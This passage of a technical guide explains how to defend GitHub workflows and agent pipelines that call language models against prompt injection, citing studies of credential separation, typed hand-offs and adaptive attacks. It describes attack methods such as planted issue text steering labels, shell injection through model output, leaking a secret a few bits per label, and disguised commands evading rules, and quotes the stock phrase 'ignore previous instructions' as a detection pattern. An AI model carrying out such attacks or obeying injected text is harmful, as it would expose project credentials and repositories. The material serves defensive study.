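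Like OpenSSH's unprivileged process, the checking stage has to parse text that an attacker may have written. It can run without credentials, so an attacker who exploits a bug in it can't steal any, but can still make it approve a bad summary. The publishing stage should therefore enforce a few simple rules, such as a maximum length and a fixed destination, which need so little code that a serious bug is unlikely.

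### What does isolation add if the model has no tools?

A tool-less model can't read its own stage's key, because the key isn't in the prompt and the model has no way to fetch it. The same is true of any other credential on the runner, such as a posting token stored in another variable.

If the summariser's model has no tools and the code around it has no faults, moving the posting token to another machine doesn't change what an injection can do. The attacker controls the summary in both designs, and the summary ends up on the same page. This is a serious objection to the extra work of isolation, and whether it holds depends on how far the developer trusts those two conditions.

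A GitHub tutorial on automating work with its hosted models includes a workflow that uses a plain model call to ask for more information on bug reports. A single block of permissions lets the workflow call the model and write to issues. The service doesn't require a separate key for the model. GitHub (2025) described two ready-made tools, a labeller and a spam moderator, that access the model through the workflow's ordinary token. One token can therefore grant both model access and write access, and a developer can separate them only by splitting the workflow into jobs with different permissions.

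| | Shared credentials | Separate credentials |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Tools** | An injection can use the model's tools next to the publishing rights, as in the archived recipe from OpenAI | An injection can use the tools and perhaps reach the model key, but can publish only through the hand-off, as in the two-job review from OpenAI |
| **No tools** | An injection controls only text, but a fault elsewhere in the job exposes every credential, as in the bug-report example from GitHub | An injection controls only text, and a fault exposes only one stage's credentials, as in the four-stage summariser |

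If prompt injection is the only threat, removing the model's tools helps more than separating the credentials. A hijacked Codex in the two-job review can search the machine for a weakness in the sandbox, while a hijacked model in GitHub's example can only write a misleading comment. But GitHub's example doesn't separate the credentials, so it depends on the model staying tool-less and on all the other software in the job behaving properly. Separating the credentials mainly protects against that other software misbehaving, and it also limits the damage if the model is later given tools.

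Faulty handling code is one such failure. Suppose the summariser saves each summary under a file name taken from the summary's first line, without checking it. An attacker might then be able to overwrite a script that the job runs later. The attacker's commands would have access to the posting token if the stages shared credentials, but only to the model key if each stage had its own. Separation helps less if the fault is in the publishing stage, which needs the posting token in any design. Complicated parsing is therefore better done in the checking stage, which has no credentials.

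Compromised dependencies are probably the best reason to isolate a tool-less model, because the attack doesn't involve the model at all. A program usually calls a model through a library, which loads other people's packages. If somebody takes over one of those packages, their code runs with all the program's rights. In *Non-interactive mode*, OpenAI warns that build scripts, tests, package installation scripts or a compromised action can read any key the developer set for the whole job. GitHub's *Secure use* similarly warns that one compromised action can expose secrets and perhaps write to the repository. In the four-stage summariser, a malicious package in the model stage gets a model key and the night's bug reports, and one in the publishing stage gets a posting token. A package used in both stages could get all three, which is a reason to write the publishing stage with as few packages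 as possible.

Developers also add tools later. For example, somebody may later want the summaries to mention related pull requests. According to Ecosyste.ms' *actions/ai-inference*, the standard GitHub action for plain model calls can connect the model to GitHub's tools for repositories, issues and pull requests with a single line. The example also supplies a personal access token, which acts with a particular person's rights, so the new tools can bring a new credential into the job. Isolation doesn't prevent this mistake, but it does mean the publishing token isn't already in the job when the tools are added. Anyone who wants the model stage to publish has to add a credential, which a colleague reviewing the change can notice.

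### Why separate variables are not enough

Keeping the model key and the posting token in separate variables in one process, and passing each only to the function that needs it, takes less work but gives weaker protection. It makes accidents less likely, but it doesn't stop an attacker whose code runs in that process, because all the code in a process shares the same memory and environment.

GitHub's *Compromised runners* describes what such an attacker can do. If a secret is in an environment variable, one standard command prints it. If the workflow inserts the secret into a script, GitHub writes that script to disk, where the attacker can read it. GitHub clears from memory any secrets that the workflow doesn't reference, but a determined attacker can collect the rest. GitHub removes known secrets from its logs, but an attacker can defeat this by printing the first four characters of a secret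 separately from the others.

Running the model and the publishing script as successive steps of one job isn't much better, since both steps use the same machine. In *Security*, OpenAI lists several ways Codex could affect a later step. A process it started may still be running after Codex exits. Codex may have overwritten the source code of the action that posts the comment. It may also have planted a Git hook, a script that the version-control program Git runs automatically, which a later step with more rights would trigger. OpenAI therefore recommends running Codex as the last step in its job and passing the output to a new job. A tool-less model couldn't do any of this, but a compromised package in its step could.

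### Making the separation hold

Separate machines give the clearest boundary between stages. GitHub's hosted service starts a new virtual machine for each job, so files and leftover processes disappear between the model stage and the publishing stage. Organisations that run jobs on their own computers don't get this automatically. *Secure use* by GitHub notes that one job can attack another by leaving files in a shared directory, or through the control socket of Docker, a program that runs software in isolated containers. OWASP recommends destroying the environment after every job. Even on separate machines, a shared cache can let one stage affect another, as it did in the attack on Cline.

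A token should give access only to the resource that its stage needs. In *Compromised runners*, GitHub ranks the credentials that a workflow can use. The job's own token comes first because it works on a single repository. Next is a deploy key, which can download and upload code in one repository, followed by tokens for an app that the owner has installed on selected repositories. GitHub says never to use older "classic" personal access tokens, which give access to every repository that their owner can reach. OWASP suggests switching off all permissions for the workflow and then granting each job what it needs. A forgotten line then makes a job fail, instead of silently leaving it with too much access as it would under a permissive default.

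For the summariser, a narrow scope isn't always available. A GitHub token with permission to write to issues can change any issue in the repository, not only the page where the summaries go. The project could publish the summaries to a separate repository, using an app token that works only there. Then someone who stole the posting token couldn't change the real bug reports.

GitHub creates a token for each job when the job starts and cancels it when the job finishes, which takes at most six hours on GitHub-hosted runners. Keys that developers store for months are more dangerous because a thief can use them long after they leak. OWASP recommends replacing these keys with a system in which GitHub confirms the workflow's identity and the outside service then issues a temporary token. Many package registries and cloud providers support this. OpenAI's *非交互模式*, the Chinese edition of *Non-interactive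 mode*, recommends a similar method instead of a stored OpenAI credential where the environment supports it.

Short credential lifetimes help most when a secret leaks into a log or comment that somebody reads later. They help much less against code running inside the job. GitHub notes that an attacker can automate the theft by sending the token to a server that uses it within fractions of a second.

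The model stage needs to use a key, but the agent or program in that stage doesn't need to see it. The Codex action keeps the OpenAI key in a separate proxy program. Codex sends its requests without a key to the proxy, which adds the key and forwards them to OpenAI. According to OpenAI, the proxy accepts only the type of request that calls the model. *Lessons from the Claude Code GitHub Action RCE* (Vaughan, 2026) contrasts this with an unpatched version of Anthropic's Claude Code action, in which the agent's process held the key and could read it from its environment.

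A proxy on the same machine protects a key only as well as the machine separates its processes. GitHub's hosted runners let the ordinary user run commands as administrator without a password, and an administrator can read the proxy's memory. OpenAI's guide shows that even a Codex restricted to reading files can expose the key this way. The action therefore removes administrator rights by default before it starts Codex. OpenAI described the setting that way in October 2025, and by September 2026 it also blocked access to Docker's control socket and removed several other Linux privileges. Each addition closes a path between two programs on the same machine, but it is hard to know whether other paths remain. For credentials to other companies' services, OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends the stronger arrangement of having a broker outside the agent's environment add the secret to approved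 requests, so that the environment never contains it.

The proxy keeps the key secret, but a hijacked agent can still send requests through it until the job ends, and the project pays for them. This risk is acceptable for a model key with a spending limit. A proxy for the posting token would be a bad substitute for a separate stage, because a hijacked agent could post under the project's name without seeing the token. The proxy would then be a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler.

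**Approval before release.** GitHub lets a project attach credentials to an "environment", such as "production", and name the people who must approve any job that uses it. The job waits, without the credential, until one of them agrees. OWASP recommends this kind of approval for publishing to critical places. It suits a monthly software release better than a nightly summary. A mistake in a release could reach every user, and somebody has time to spend half an hour checking it, whereas a person who has approved a hundred harmless summaries will probably stop reading them.

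### Keeping models out of the publishing stage

Having another model approve the summaries would avoid tiring out the approver, but a model would then be reading text that may be hostile on the same machine as the posting token, which the separation was meant to prevent. The publishing stage would show the model the summary, ask whether it's safe to post, and post it if the answer is yes. If an attacker wrote the summary, it could include a passage addressed to the reviewing model.

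OpenAI's Auto-review works somewhat like this. One Codex agent decides whether another may take an action outside its sandbox. The *Codex Manual* says Auto-review "is not a deterministic security guarantee" and can make mistakes, especially when someone tries to deceive it. It may well catch many bad actions, and for an agent that has to act, it is better than no review. A publishing stage can have a firmer boundary because it only has to post a string.

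A developer who wants a second model to review the summary can run it in its own stage, between the model stage and the publishing stage, with a model key but no posting token. The second model should have no tools, and ordinary code should accept only "post" or "hold" as its answer. If the attacker fools this model too, the summary is posted as it would have been without the review, but the attacker gains no new way to reach the posting token.

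## How can the model's text become an action in a later stage?

A publishing stage that runs no model may still receive a string that an attacker chose. If a script uses that string to decide what to change, or inserts it into a command, the attacker gains some control over the stage with write permission without holding its token. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) calls this prompt-to-script injection, in which injected text shapes a model's output and a later script acts on that output. In prompt-to-agent injection, the injected text steers tools that the model can request. Taking away the model's tools stops prompt-to-agent injection but not prompt-to-script injection, because there the developer's own code performs the action.

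### The issue labeller in the Codex repository

OpenAI develops Codex in a public GitHub repository, where a workflow called *Issue Labeler* labels each new issue (a bug report or request). The version OpenAI updated on 17 February 2026 chooses the labels in one job and applies them in another.

1. A stranger opens an issue. The Codex action normally runs only for people who can write to the repository, but this workflow opens it to everyone.
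2. The first job inserts the issue's number, title and text into a prompt that describes 24 labels. This job has an OpenAI key and a GitHub token that can only read the repository.
3. Codex returns a list of labels in JSON, a common text format for structured data, and GitHub passes it to the second job.
4. The second job can write to issues but has no OpenAI key. Its script checks that the output contains a list, then runs a command that adds every label on the list to the issue.

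An attacker can write an issue with a paragraph that dictates the labels. If Codex complies, the second job applies them with its own token. Codex never had permission to label anything, and neither did the attacker. (Codex is an agent, so the paragraph could also steer the commands it runs in the first job, but the token there can't write.)

The damage is small because OpenAI wrote the second job carefully. Its script takes the issue's number from GitHub's record of the event, so the attacker can label only their own issue. It adds the suggested labels and never removes existing ones because of the model's output. It also keeps Codex's output in a variable and passes each label to the command as a separate argument, so the shell, the program that runs the script's commands, doesn't interpret a label as code.

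The check on the labels is weaker. The list of 24 is only in the prompt. The output format Codex must follow accepts any strings, and the second job doesn't compare them with the list. The labelling command fails if the repository has no label of that name, so the attacker is limited to existing labels, but can choose any of them, including ones the maintainers meant to apply themselves.

### From a wrong label to an executed command

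Wang and colleagues describe a much worse flaw in GitHub's starter template for summarising new issues. The template inserted the model's summary directly into the text of a shell command, between single quotation marks. It called the model without tools and posted the reply as a comment, all in one job with permission to write to issues.

GitHub makes such insertions before the shell reads the command, so the shell can't distinguish the developer's characters from the model's. An apostrophe in the summary ends the quoted text, and the shell treats whatever follows as part of the command. Even an innocent summary containing "doesn't" could have broken the command. An attacker who got the model to write an apostrophe followed by suitable text could run commands on the runner, with access to the job's token.

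This kind of flaw is older than language models. GitHub's *Script injections* illustrates it with the title of a pull request and warns that even a branch name can contain an attack. Adding a model call probably makes the flaw easier to miss, because a developer who would distrust a stranger's title may treat a model's summary of it as the program's own text.

GitHub recommends storing the untrusted value in an environment variable and referring to it in the script. If the reference is in double quotation marks, the shell passes on the contents without running them. The template already stored the summary in such a variable, but the command didn't use it. GitHub corrected the template in late February 2026, but projects that had copied it kept the old version.

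Splitting the template into two jobs would not have fixed the flaw, because the attacker's commands would have run in the second job, which has the token that can write to issues. Separate credentials would only have kept the attacker from using the model access. Using the variable stops those commands from running, but the attacker can still control what the comment says.

An attack can also make a later stage act on the wrong target without executing any code. Google's official example for its Gemini command-line agent collected a batch of issues, and Gemini returned a list of issue numbers with labels for each. A second job checked the labels but not whether the numbers belonged to the batch. One planted issue could therefore change the labels on any other issue or pull request in the project. Google updated the example after Wang and colleagues reported the problem.

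Checking the issue numbers the model returns against the batch protects issues outside the batch, but a planted issue can still affect other issues in the same prompt. OpenAI's labeller avoids this by handling one issue per run and never accepting an issue number from the model.

### How common is prompt-to-script injection?

Wang and colleagues searched for both kinds of injection in 13,392 GitHub workflows that each used at least one AI-related action, drawn from 10,792 repositories. They built a program, TaintAWI, that uses taint analysis, a standard way of tracing untrusted data through software. It labels any value a stranger can write, such as an issue's title, as tainted and checks whether that value reaches a risky operation.

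Ordinary taint analysis tracks copied data. If a script copies an issue's title into a variable and the variable into a command, the command is tainted. This doesn't work across a model call, because the reply may share no words with the issue even when the attacker has determined every character of it. TaintAWI therefore also treats all output from a model call as tainted if a tainted value reaches the call's prompt.

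Models resist many injections, so the rule overstates the danger by design, but a developer who treats the summary as if a stranger had written it makes the same assumption. Without the rule, the program found only 103 of the confirmed cases, none of them prompt-to-script.

| Result | Workflows |
| --- | --- |
| Examined | 13,392 |
| Contained a path from a stranger's text to a risky point | 881 |
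| Blocked that path by limiting who could start the model | 362 |
| Flagged by TaintAWI | 519 |
| Confirmed as exploitable by manual review | 496 |
| Prompt-to-script, among the confirmed cases | 419 |
| Prompt-to-agent, among the confirmed cases | 103 |
| Both, among the confirmed cases | 26 |

Of the 496 confirmed cases, 393 used actions/ai-inference, the GitHub action for plain model calls, which normally only returns text. The collection contained 795 workflows with this action, so about half were exploitable by the study's standard. Of the 5,212 workflows with Anthropic's Claude Code action, a far more powerful agent, 13 were exploitable.

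This is partly because Anthropic's action can restrict who starts it, while ai-inference has no such setting. A plain model call is also of little use in a workflow unless a script acts on the reply. Developers who choose a model without tools often write that script themselves, and many of them trusted the reply when they did.

GitHub closed GitHub Models, the model service built for these workflows, on 30 July 2026 (GitHub, 2026). Many of the 393 workflows have probably stopped working as a result, but their scripts will still have the same flaw if somebody connects them to another model.

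The 496 workflows are ones that an attacker could exploit, whether or not anyone has. Wang and colleagues analysed the files without running them, then reviewed the flagged cases by hand. They assumed the attacker was an outsider who can open issues, submit pull requests and post comments but can't change the workflow or its secrets. They acknowledge that static analysis can flag a path that fails in practice, for example because a secret is missing or the workflow no longer runs.

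Some of the affected repositories are probably inactive. Of the 343 previously unreported cases, Wang and colleagues prioritized 187 in repositories with at least one star (a user's bookmark) or one successful workflow run. The other 156 presumably had neither. Maintainers sent 26 responses and had accepted or fixed 24 of the cases by the time of writing. OpenAI acknowledged the report about its labeller.

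The severity varies too. The Codex labeller is on the researchers' list, although its second job seems to allow nothing worse than wrong labels. In 391 cases the attacker could influence a change on GitHub, such as a label or comment, and 307 cases involved running a shell or tool. Those 307 may not all have let attackers run their own commands, because a script that safely applies a label also uses a shell. Attackers could run their own commands in at least the 93 flagged workflows that copied GitHub's old template. Because those workflows copied the same mistake, the total of 496 overstates the number of independent mistakes.

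However, TaintAWI missed some vulnerabilities. The researchers checked 400 warnings that four other scanners had raised and TaintAWI had not, and found that 13 were real.

### Checks on the hand-off

Wang and colleagues recommend checking model output against strict lists of allowed values or typed schemas, which define the fields an output must have and what each may contain. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* also recommends fixed formats and fixed choices between the steps of an agent. These checks differ greatly in strength, and the table lists them from strongest to weakest.

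| Check | What the code accepts | What the attacker can still choose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed choices | One value from a list the developer wrote | The most harmful value on the list |
| Numbers and ranges | For example, a whole number from 0 to 10 | Any number in the range |
| Typed fields | Named fields, each holding a date, a number, a string and so on | Any content that fits the type, which for a string is anything |
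| References to stored data | The number of an item the program has stored | The wrong item, which may itself contain the attacker's text |
| Free text with filters | Any text that passes the filter | Almost any statement |

**Fixed choices** can often replace text that seems to need a model's wording. In GitHub's tutorial workflow that asks for more information on bug reports, the model returns "pass" if a report is complete and otherwise writes a friendly reply to its author. An attacker can make the model write a reply and control what it says. The model could instead give three yes-or-no answers on whether the report describes the steps, the expected and actual behaviour, and the user's system. Ordinary code could then post a sentence the developer wrote for each missing item. The author would get nearly the same help, and the attacker could choose among only eight outcomes.

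**Numbers** need a limited range. A whole number can't contain a shell command, but without an upper limit it can encode a message of any length. For example, a 128-bit secret fits in a 39-digit number.

**Typed fields** vary most in strength, which depends on the loosest field. The Codex labeller requires a list of strings, which guarantees that the next script can read the list but doesn't restrict what the strings contain. Allowing only the 24 permitted labels would make each string a fixed choice and take very little work.

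**References** work well if the program made the list they point into. Suppose the bug-report summariser picks the night's most important report by number, and the publishing stage looks up that report's title and prints it at the top of the page. Code can check that the number belongs to one of that night's reports, a check missing from Google's example. But a stranger wrote the title, so the publishing stage has to handle it as carefully as text written by the model.

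The summariser has to output **free text**, because its job is to write a summary. A filter can limit the text's length and remove links, images and invisible characters, but it can't check whether the text is true. The publishing script should pass this text on only as data, and no later step should make decisions based on the text's content.

The receiving stage has to run these checks, because an attacker who has taken over the model stage's machine, perhaps through a compromised package, can send the next stage anything. Many model providers can force a reply into a given format, which helps prevent formatting mistakes and limits what an injected model can write, but it doesn't constrain an attacker who controls the machine. GitHub's system for running agents also checks their output in a separate job before applying it.

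Wang and colleagues also suggest giving the agent only the issue's number and letting it fetch the text with a restricted command, instead of placing the text in the prompt. This seems weaker than their other advice. It separates the developer's instructions from the stranger's text a little more clearly, but the model still reads the text and now needs a tool to do so. For a summariser or labeller, it is better for ordinary code to fetch the issue.

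### How much a label can leak

Fixed choices also limit how much an injected model can disclose in each run. A choice among *N* values can carry log₂ *N* bits of information, so a labeller that gives each issue exactly one of eight public labels can disclose 3 bits per run. If the model can see a secret, an attacker could file an issue that makes it encode the first three bits as a label, then another issue for the next three. A 128-bit secret would take at least 43 runs, while a free-text field could carry it in one, as 32 hexadecimal characters.

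| What the attacker sees after each run | Bits per run | Minimum runs for 128 bits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes or no | 1 | 128 |
| One of eight labels | 3 | 43 |
| A whole number from 0 to 999 | about 10 | 13 |
| Any combination of 24 labels | 24 | 6 |
| Free text of 32 hexadecimal characters | 128 | 1 |

The fourth row is roughly the Codex labeller if its script enforced the list of 24 labels. The prompt restricts which labels can be combined, for example by allowing only one of "bug", "enhancement" and "documentation", but no code enforces this, and an injected model may ignore the prompt. Allowing several labels at once lets data leak about seven times as fast as allowing one of eight. This labeller may have nothing secret to leak, since the repository is public and the Codex action keeps the OpenAI key in a separate proxy.

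These numbers hold only if the model follows every injection and encodes the bits correctly, so a real attack would probably need more runs. If the code applies no label when the output is invalid, "no label" becomes a ninth visible outcome, which lowers the minimum to 41 runs. Falling back to one of the eight labels removes the extra outcome.

Forty-three strange issues from one account might attract attention, and a limit on runs per user would slow the attack down. Replacing the secret between runs works better, because the attacker then collects pieces of different secrets. GitHub's job tokens change between runs, but an API key may stay the same for months. Any of these hand-offs can also reveal a one-bit secret in a single run, such as whether the project has an unpublished report of a security hole in its login code.

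### Passing typed values to a model that can act

In a pipeline that follows the principle, the model's output goes to ordinary code. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) studies a harder case, in which the receiver is another model with tools. It builds on Willison's Dual LLM pattern, in which a quarantined model reads the untrusted text but can't act, and a privileged model acts without seeing that text. In Willison's version, the privileged model can pass along the quarantined model's results in sealed variables but can't read them. This prevents injection, but it also prevents the privileged model from basing a decision on anything in the text.

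Jacob and colleagues let the quarantined model send the privileged model whole numbers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list. They argue that none of these can contain an instruction. They also allow short lists of such values, but cap the length because a long list of numbers could spell out a message. The quarantined model can send free text only in sealed variables.

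Three agents use this design. One, a shopping agent, has a quarantined model that gives each product review two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for its relevance. The agent's privileged model receives only the median scores and the number of reviews. Another, a calendar agent, has a quarantined model that reads emails from the other person and returns the times they suggested, chosen from fixed one-hour slots.

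The third agent, which fixes bugs, has a more elaborate hand-off. A quarantined agent studies the bug report and the code, then returns the bug's category, an estimate of the fix's size, and a list of suspicious regions in the code. It identifies each region by line numbers and by the file's position in a numbered list that the program made beforehand, because a file name would be free text. A planning model that hasn't seen the report drafts three plans from these values. A quarantined judge that has seen the report picks one and returns only its number. The privileged agent then writes the fix on a clean copy of the code.

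| Agent | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, typed hand-off | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, typed hand-off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shopping (GPT-4o) | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar (GPT-4o) | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing (GPT-5.2) | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The completion rates come from runs without an attack. The restriction did not measurably lower them for shopping and scheduling, presumably because a few scores or time slots contain nearly everything the privileged model needs. The bug fixer, however, completed about a third fewer tasks. Jacob and colleagues attribute this drop to the importance of ordinary language in real bug reports, and a category with some line numbers does leave out most of what the person wrote.

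The zeros are weak evidence on their own, because each experiment used one fixed injection, and Nasr and colleagues showed that such tests are misleading. The stronger reason to believe them is that the hand-off has no field in which to write an instruction, whatever the injection says and whichever model reads the text.

An attack also counted as successful in the tests only if it had one specific effect. For the bug fixer, the agent had to create a particular unwanted file. For the calendar agent, a marked phrase from the user's private events had to appear in an email. Steering the bug fixer to the wrong file would not have counted. Jacob and colleagues treat this kind of deception as a separate problem and say that their method doesn't prevent it.

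### Valid values that are wrong

Suppose a planted bug report leads the quarantined agent to place the fault in the code that checks passwords. The agent returns a real file, real line numbers and the category "incorrect conditional logic", all of which pass validation. The privileged agent may find that the code is fine, or it may change a working password check to fix a fault that doesn't exist.

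A type check can't catch a wrong value that is permitted, because it tests only whether the value is permitted. The most damage one injected hand-off can do is therefore the harm caused by the worst permitted value. If the permitted values form a fixed list, a developer can work out that harm by checking what each one triggers. For example, if another program closes every issue labeled "duplicate", permitting that seemingly harmless label lets strangers' text close issues. The developer can remove the option or have a person confirm it.

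A program can catch some wrong values by comparing them with data that the model didn't produce. For example, a calendar program can reject a slot when the user is already busy. OpenAI's labeller avoids the need to check the issue number by taking it directly from GitHub. In the shopping agent, a separate model call scores each review and the program takes the median, so one hostile review among twenty can barely move the result, though an attacker who posts eleven of the twenty can still move it a great deal.

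A developer can also allow changes in only one direction. If a labeller may raise an issue's priority but never lower it, an injection can't make it downgrade a serious bug that a maintainer has already marked as urgent. The injection can still cause false alarms, and forty issues wrongly marked as urgent could make a real one hard to find.

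## How much does separation reduce successful attacks in tests?

In a March 2026 experiment, taking the sending tool away from the model that reads emails stopped nearly every attack. Cheng and Tsao (*Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*) ran the same attacks against two versions of an email assistant, one built as a single agent and the other as two agents with different tools.

The attacks came from LLMail-Inject, a Microsoft challenge whose participants planted instructions in emails. The assistant had to summarise the inbox, and attackers tried to make it send an unauthorised message. From 461,640 submissions, Cheng and Tsao kept 22,899 distinct attacks that had worked in the challenge's first phase. They ran them against a single agent, built on OpenAI's gpt-5-mini, that could both read and send emails. 97.2% of the attacks failed, and Cheng and Tsao used the 649 that succeeded to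 test the other designs.

In the two-agent design, a reader agent processed the emails, and its only tool stored a summary. A second agent could fetch that summary and send email, but never saw the original messages. The reader wrote free text in one version and filled in a JSON form in the other, with fields for the sender, the subject, a summary and action items. Cheng and Tsao also tried the JSON form with a single agent that could still send email.

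| Scenario | Attacks | Successes: one agent, JSON | Successes: two agents, free text | Successes: two agents, JSON |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two emails | 149 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Ten emails | 211 | 30 | 1 | 0 |
| Ten emails, with retrieval | 116 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Ten emails, with retrieval; steal budget figures | 173 | 49 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 649 | 92 (14.18%) | 2 (0.31%) | 0 (0%) |

Most of the protection came from dividing the tools between two agents. A single agent that writes JSON can still send an email while it reads the attacker's text. Adding JSON to the two-agent design stopped the last two successful attacks, but a difference that small could easily be chance.

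Using several agents isn't a defence in itself. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports that injections passed in messages between agents succeeded 31% of the time in a six-agent test system.

### What zero successes in 649 means

If 649 independent attempts all fail, the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate *p* is about 0.46%, found by solving (1 − *p*)⁶⁴⁹ = 0.05. If the true rate were one in 217, all 649 attempts would still fail about 5% of the time.

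The independence assumption is doubtful, because participants in a challenge probably submit many variations on the same idea. The bound also applies only to attacks like those in the sample, which people wrote to fool older assistants without a second agent. Someone attacking the two-agent design would study it to find the rare text that gets through and could then reuse it, so testing more of the old attacks would not show how often that person could succeed.

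The starting rate was 100% because Cheng and Tsao selected 649 attacks that had already worked once against the single agent. Models vary from run to run, so some of these attacks might have failed a second time without any defence, but Cheng and Tsao don't report a second run. This variation is unlikely to explain a fall from 649 successful attacks to two, but it exaggerates the improvement somewhat. Cheng and Tsao also never ran the other 22,250 attacks against the two-agent design.

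Injected content still reached 63.7% of the summaries in the full design. Cheng and Tsao measured this with a simple program that searched for email addresses, fragments of tool requests and stock phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", and recorded matches without blocking anything. The figure is rough because the program might flag a harmless address or miss a reworded instruction. But the attackers' text evidently often reached the agent that could send email, and that agent didn't follow it.

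The zero therefore has two causes, one much stronger than the other. The reader agent couldn't send email because the software gave it no tool to do so, which would hold for any model. The second agent had an email tool but didn't obey the instructions that leaked through. That is learned behaviour, and Cheng and Tsao tested it in only one model.

A pipeline with a tool-less model stage and a publishing stage without a model would differ from this experiment mainly in the publishing stage, because the reader's storage tool does little more than return a string. An injection can't redirect a summary to an attacker if ordinary code always sends it to the same address, so separation can probably prevent that attack more often than the experiment suggests. Cheng and Tsao, who work for the security company Trend Micro, describe dividing only the tools, so the experiment provides no evidence about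 separate credentials. They also don't report how well the two-agent assistant did its normal job.

The experiment also counted only unauthorised emails as successful attacks. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal analysis of several defences, gives an example of harm that this count can miss. In a Dual LLM design, an injection can make the quarantined model copy private notes into a reply that the privileged model already planned to send.

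### Attackers who know the design

*Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes a static attacker, who knows an agent's tools but not its defence, from an adaptive one, who knows the defence and writes text to evade it. Any claim that a defence is robust depends on how it performs against the adaptive attacker. Cheng and Tsao acknowledge testing only fixed attacks.

Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) warn in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that researchers have mostly used fixed lists of attacks to test defences that work outside the model. The defences that Nasr and colleagues later broke had earned their good scores on such lists. Narisetty and colleagues ran a small adaptive test of Progent, a program that checks each tool call against a set of permissions. Progent reduced the success rate of fixed attacks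 from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the adaptive attack succeeded only 2.6% of the time. They suspect that disguising the malicious request also made it less persuasive to the agent, so the low figure may reflect a weak attack. The test used one small model, and Narisetty and colleagues work for LaunchSafe, which develops security tools for agents.

Two other studies from 2026 ran adaptive attacks on designs that separate reading from acting. In *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026), one agent reads a bug report and another repairs the code. The second agent receives only hints of up to 100 characters that a model has screened for injections, not the report itself. Fixed attacks succeeded in 97.0% of cases against an undefended GPT-5.2 agent and in none against the pair.

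In the adaptive attack, Hu and colleagues first used a model to write malicious hints and improve them over 100 rounds, based on how the acting agent responded. They then planted an instruction in the bug report telling the reading agent to copy one of these hints word for word. The reading agent complied every time. The acting agent resisted the hints in single-step tests, but over whole tasks it carried out the malicious action in 11 of 232 cases (4.7%).

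Hu and colleagues ran those 11 cases five more times each, saw no successes in 55 runs, and concluded that the original successes were random. But if every run had a 4.7% chance of success, all 55 would still fail about 7% of the time. An attacker can also take advantage of randomness by trying again. At 4.7% per attempt, 20 independent attempts give a 62% chance of at least one success. Hu and colleagues also left out an attack optimised over several steps because it would have cost too much, so a better-funded attacker might succeed more than 4.7% of the time.

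*AgentSys* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested a looser separation. Temporary worker agents read the results of tool calls and return structured values to a main agent. The workers can also request tool calls, which another model must approve. On the AgentDojo benchmark with GPT-4o-mini, isolating the workers alone reduced the attack success rate from 30.66% to 2.19%, and the full system reduced it to 0.78%. Against the full system, a handwritten adaptive attack succeeded 1.43% of the time and an automated one 2.06%. The automated attack's success rate was 6.94% in the banking tasks.

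| Design | No defence, fixed attacks | With defence, fixed attacks | With defence, best adaptive attack tried |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two agents with JSON (Cheng and Tsao) | 100%, by selection | 0% | Not tested |
| Typed hand-off, bug fixing (Jacob and colleagues) | 98.9% | 0% | Not tested |
| Short hints, bug fixing (Hu and colleagues) | 97.0% | 0% | 4.7% |
| Isolated workers, office tasks (Wen and colleagues) | 30.66% | 0.78% | 2.06% |

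The results can't be ranked because the tasks and models differ too much. But in both adaptive tests, the attack success rate rose from near zero to only a few percent, far below the 90% that Nasr and colleagues reached against most defences inside the model. The attacks in these two tests had smaller budgets, which may explain some of the difference. Both designs still let text reach the acting model. Wen and colleagues point out that a field for a person's name can hold an instruction. The typed hand-off prevents this by allowing only numbers and fixed choices.

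No one seems to have published an adaptive test of a pipeline whose second stage is ordinary code as of early December 2026. With no second model to persuade, the attacker in such a test would have to find a mistake in the checks or in the publishing script. *The Stochastic Deputy* (2026) argues for assuming from the start that the attacker controls the agent completely, which makes evidence that the model is hard to hijack irrelevant. A developer can apply this to the bug-report summariser by replacing the model with a program that returns hostile strings, then checking what the later stages do with them.

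### Starting from a hijacked agent

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, September 2026) also begins its test after the hijack. Its benchmark has 313 cases and no injected text. Most of the cases are actions that an agent on a Windows computer might request. The design has four roles: a planner proposes an action, fixed rules approve or reject it, an executor runs only approved actions, and an auditor reviews the log.

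The main security test used 117 commands that disguise a forbidden operation, for example by writing a file's location in an unusual form. Jing counted a command as permitted if the rules called for confirmation, assuming that a hijacked agent would confirm its own request.

| Protection | Disguised commands permitted |
| --- | --- |
| None | 98.3% |
| Rules applied to the command's text | 43.6% |
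| All four roles | 30.8% |
| All four roles and an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% |

Separating the roles still let through almost a third of the commands. The sandbox stopped most of those because it restricts where a command can write, however the command is worded, whereas a rule that inspects text has to anticipate every way a command could be disguised. This is a good reason to withhold permissions where possible and to use checks on the hand-off for attacks that withholding permissions can't stop.

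Instructions to the model did much worse. Jing told three models to require approval before anything dangerous and gave them 59 disguised commands. Counted the same way, Claude Opus 5 allowed 53, a DeepSeek model allowed 56 and GPT-6 Astra allowed all 59.

The protected system also refused 6 of 54 legitimate tasks (11.1%). All six refusals came from the sandbox, which allowed writing in fewer places than the rules did, so aligning the two might allow some of these tasks.

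The 7.7% comes from a simulation of the sandbox. Jing reran 94 of the commands in the real sandbox and got 66 usable results. Five of those 66 commands took effect, or 7.6%. The simulation had also predicted five successes, but none of them was among the five commands that took effect. One command that did take effect deleted a file on another drive, outside the agent's workspace, which the sandbox should have prevented. The study had one author and used one computer, so it is better evidence for which kinds of protection matter than for the exact rates.

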